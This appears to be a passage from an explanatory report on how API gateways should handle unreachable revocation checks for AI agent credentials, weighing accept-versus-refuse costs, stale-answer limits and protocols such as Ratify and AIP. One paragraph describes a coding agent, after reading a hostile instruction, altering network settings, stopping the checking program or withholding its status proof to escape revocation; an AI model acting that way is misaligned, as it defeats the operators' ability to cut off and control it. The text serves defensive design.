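An attacker's ability to block the check affects the decision only for losses between about $20 and $2,000. For smaller losses the gateway can accept the call anyway, and for larger ones it should refuse even after an innocent failure. These amounts are illustrative, and a company may find *L* hard to estimate because one accepted call can lead to many more.

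### Can the agent or a thief block the check?

A thief who has copied an agent's token usually cannot block the queries that a data-centre gateway sends to the issuer, so these checks should fail no more often for revoked credentials than for valid ones. The web's experience is therefore a much weaker argument against soft-fail for these gateways than for browsers.

The argument for refusing is stronger if the gateway runs on the same machine as the agent. A coding agent that can run commands might change the network settings or stop the program that makes the checks, for example after reading a hostile instruction. If the agent must supply proof of its own status, as with heartbeat credentials, it can leave the proof out, so the gateway must refuse any call without it.

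Some designs let the person or company that granted the access host the revocation list, which is one of three options in Ratify's documentation for its agent credentials. A thief who broke into that person's server could steal the keys and take the list offline. Attackers elsewhere might also flood the issuer with traffic or tamper with DNS to redirect the gateway's queries.

A gateway can often learn more by retrying the check and by seeing whether other agents' checks are failing too. In the example, if failures are independent, two checks in a row fail for only 1 in 10,000 valid calls, so two missing answers would raise the probability of revocation to about 91%. But if every agent's checks are failing, the issuer is probably offline, and a missing answer is little evidence that any one agent has been revoked.

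Pushed revocation messages create a different problem. In *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, Li and Feigenbaum (2001) pointed out that a relying party may accept a revoked certificate if the notice fails to reach it. The gateways cut off in Liu and colleagues' experiments were in this position. They were not waiting for an answer to a query, so a rule about missing answers would have helped only if they also expected regular messages confirming that the connection worked.

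### What happens when the issuer goes offline?

If every gateway refuses agents it cannot check, an outage at the issuer stops all of those agents at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each make ten calls a minute and the issuer is offline for two and a half hours, as Let's Encrypt was in May 2026. The gateways would have to accept or refuse 1.5 million calls. With the earlier figures, refusing them all would cost about $3 million and accepting them all about $150,000. Accepting is much cheaper if the outage is an accident, but a gateway that always accepts during outages gives thieves a reason to cause one.

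A strict rule instead lets attackers stop agents from working by cutting off status checks. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes a system that blocks every action by an agent if the machine running it has gone too long without contacting a central authority. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who keeps the network down could halt all agents in the affected area. It recommends backup connections and a second authority in another region, which would make the attack harder but not impossible.

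The paper accepts this risk even for medical monitoring and energy grids, because it considers preventing actions under outdated rules safer. That seems doubtful for an agent that alerts nurses when a patient's condition worsens. Here the loss from stopping a valid agent could be larger than the loss from serving a revoked one, in which case the formula would favour letting it send alerts. The hospital could still refuse that agent's requests to change a patient's medication.

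A service that uses heartbeat credentials also refuses, by design, any agent whose status it cannot check. Agents keep working during an issuer outage, but if a parent agent crashes, every agent below it stops.

### Accepting an older answer

A gateway that cannot get a new answer often still has an old one. It then only needs the probability that the issuer has revoked the credential since that answer. If a share *λ* of valid credentials is revoked each day, and nobody can interfere with the checks, the gateway can accept an old answer for approximately:

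*B* ÷ ((*B* + *L*) × *λ*) days

The table uses a *λ* of 0.1% and keeps *B* at $2. In the last column, attackers block every check on a newly revoked credential, while 1% of checks on valid ones fail.

| Loss from serving a revoked agent | Oldest acceptable answer, no interference | Oldest acceptable answer, attackers block checks |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20 days | 4.8 hours |
| $10,000 | 4.8 hours | 2.9 minutes |
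| $1 million | 2.9 minutes | 1.7 seconds |

Ratify recommends that an API gateway refresh its revocation list every minute. If a refresh fails, the gateway keeps using its last list until that list is five minutes old, then refuses the agent. The limit is two minutes for voice calls and one hour for robots and other systems that work offline. On the assumptions in the last column, a five-minute limit would suit actions that could cause a loss of about $5,800.

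Singla (2026), in *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, sets limits according to the risk of the action. His proposal, an individual Internet-Draft, has three tiers:

- For low-risk actions, a gateway may use a signed revocation list for up to 15 minutes after its issue. It must refuse the agent if it has no newer list by then.
- For sensitive actions, the gateway must query the issuer's registry on every request, may not save the answer, and must refuse if the registry is unreachable.
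- For regulated or high-value settings, the agent and gateway must also prove their identities to each other with certificates, and the gateway must be able to check certificates by OCSP or an equivalent method.

A token's riskiest permission determines the token's tier. If one token lets an agent read a public calendar and make payments, and payments are in the second tier, a registry outage also stops the agent from reading the calendar. Separate tokens would avoid this.

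Reading can be riskier than writing. Zhou and Zhang note that nobody can undo a disclosure. Reading a confidential contract may therefore require a more recent status check than writing a draft that someone can delete.

### Waiting instead of refusing

A gateway can also hold a call until it gets an answer. If a short wait costs 5 cents instead of the $2 for a refusal, the threshold for a $100 loss falls from 2% to 0.05%. Since 0.1% of credentials are revoked, waiting would be worthwhile even after a random failure. The advantage disappears if the outage lasts long enough to make the delay expensive.

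*OpenPort Protocol* (2026) specifies that an agent's request to change something only creates a draft, unless an administrator has allowed immediate execution for a limited time. The drafts are meant for review in general, but a gateway could also use them to hold requests during an outage and carry them out once the issuer confirms the agent's status. The gateway would need to check the status just before carrying out each draft, because in Santos-Grueiro's Kubernetes test a paused request still took effect after he had removed its permission.

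For high-impact work, Liu and colleagues suggest responding to a revocation by pausing new calls until the gateways confirm it, checking each call directly, or ending the affected part of the task. They do not recommend one rule for every application, because stopping valid work does more harm in some applications than in others. A limit on the number of calls, which South also recommends, would cap the damage if a gateway accepted a revoked credential during an outage.

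### Who should decide how recent the answer must be?

The cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998) that the relying party should decide how recent the evidence of a certificate's validity must be, because it bears the risk of accepting a bad one. An electronic badge reader guarding a sensitive room might require proof from the past day that a visitor still works for the company, which a weekly revocation list cannot provide. Rivest concluded that issuing lists on a fixed schedule was wrong in principle.

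He proposed giving each certificate a period in which the issuer guaranteed it, followed by a period in which it was probably still good. During the second period, a relying party could accept the certificate if little was at stake, or ask the holder to fetch a newer one. The guarantee would not cover a stolen key, so the holder would also present a separate, recent statement that nobody had reported the key as compromised.

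In *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, McDaniel and Rubin (2001) replied that these objections depended on the setting Rivest had assumed. They found that CRLs were the most efficient method in some settings. They also disputed who bears the risk, according to Li and Feigenbaum. A shopper who sends a credit card number to an impostor has only limited liability for the fraud, while the real merchant may lose its reputation.

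Li and Feigenbaum answered that the main loss from a single fraud still falls on the shopper or the shopper's insurer. They added that merchants and CAs can recommend a limit on the age of status information but cannot enforce it, because only the relying party decides whether to accept the certificate. An insurer can enforce its own limit afterwards by refusing to pay unless the customer proves that the information was recent enough. But even a strict relying party cannot get information newer than what the issuer publishes.

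Rivest's reason often does not hold for agents, because the company running the gateway may not be the one that suffers the loss. In the Drift theft, Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens but its customers lost the data. A gateway operator in that position might choose a loose limit to avoid complaints about refused calls. Li and Feigenbaum's point about enforcement still applies, so it would make sense for the data's owner to set the limit and for the gateway to enforce it. It would also make sense for the gateway to record which status information it used, so that after an outage the owner could find calls that the gateway accepted after a revocation.

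Singla's protocol takes the decision away from the gateway's operator. A shared catalogue assigns each permission to a tier, and an operator who picks a looser tier for speed or availability violates the protocol. This protects data owners from careless operators, but the catalogue cannot reflect that the same action may harm some companies more than others.

### What identity services do by default

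Microsoft chose to keep existing users working when the main service of its identity platform, Entra, fails. A backup issues new access tokens for existing sessions, which account for more than 90% of logins, but refuses new sessions. When the backup cannot check a condition such as the user's current role, it uses information from the start of the session. It still honours revocations it has already received.

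An administrator can turn this default off for sensitive applications, and the backup then refuses access if it can't check a condition. This can block more people than intended. For example, if the stricter policy applies only to administrators, the backup also refuses ordinary employees during an outage because it can't confirm that they aren't administrators.

The backup accepts users who logged in with the same application and device in the past three days, according to Microsoft. It cannot check again whether a certificate has been revoked, so it relies on the result saved with the session. Microsoft therefore advises administrators who need to cut someone off sooner to revoke the session itself.

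For software, the outcome depends on how a company has registered it. Programs that use "managed identities", whose credentials Azure handles, have a backup service in their region, but programs registered as ordinary "service principals" do not. In an outage, one agent could therefore keep getting new tokens while another doing the same work stops when its current token expires.

Other systems, such as the agent identity system described in Clawdentity's *Revocation Model*, let the operator choose whether to accept or refuse agents when the revocation list is out of date.
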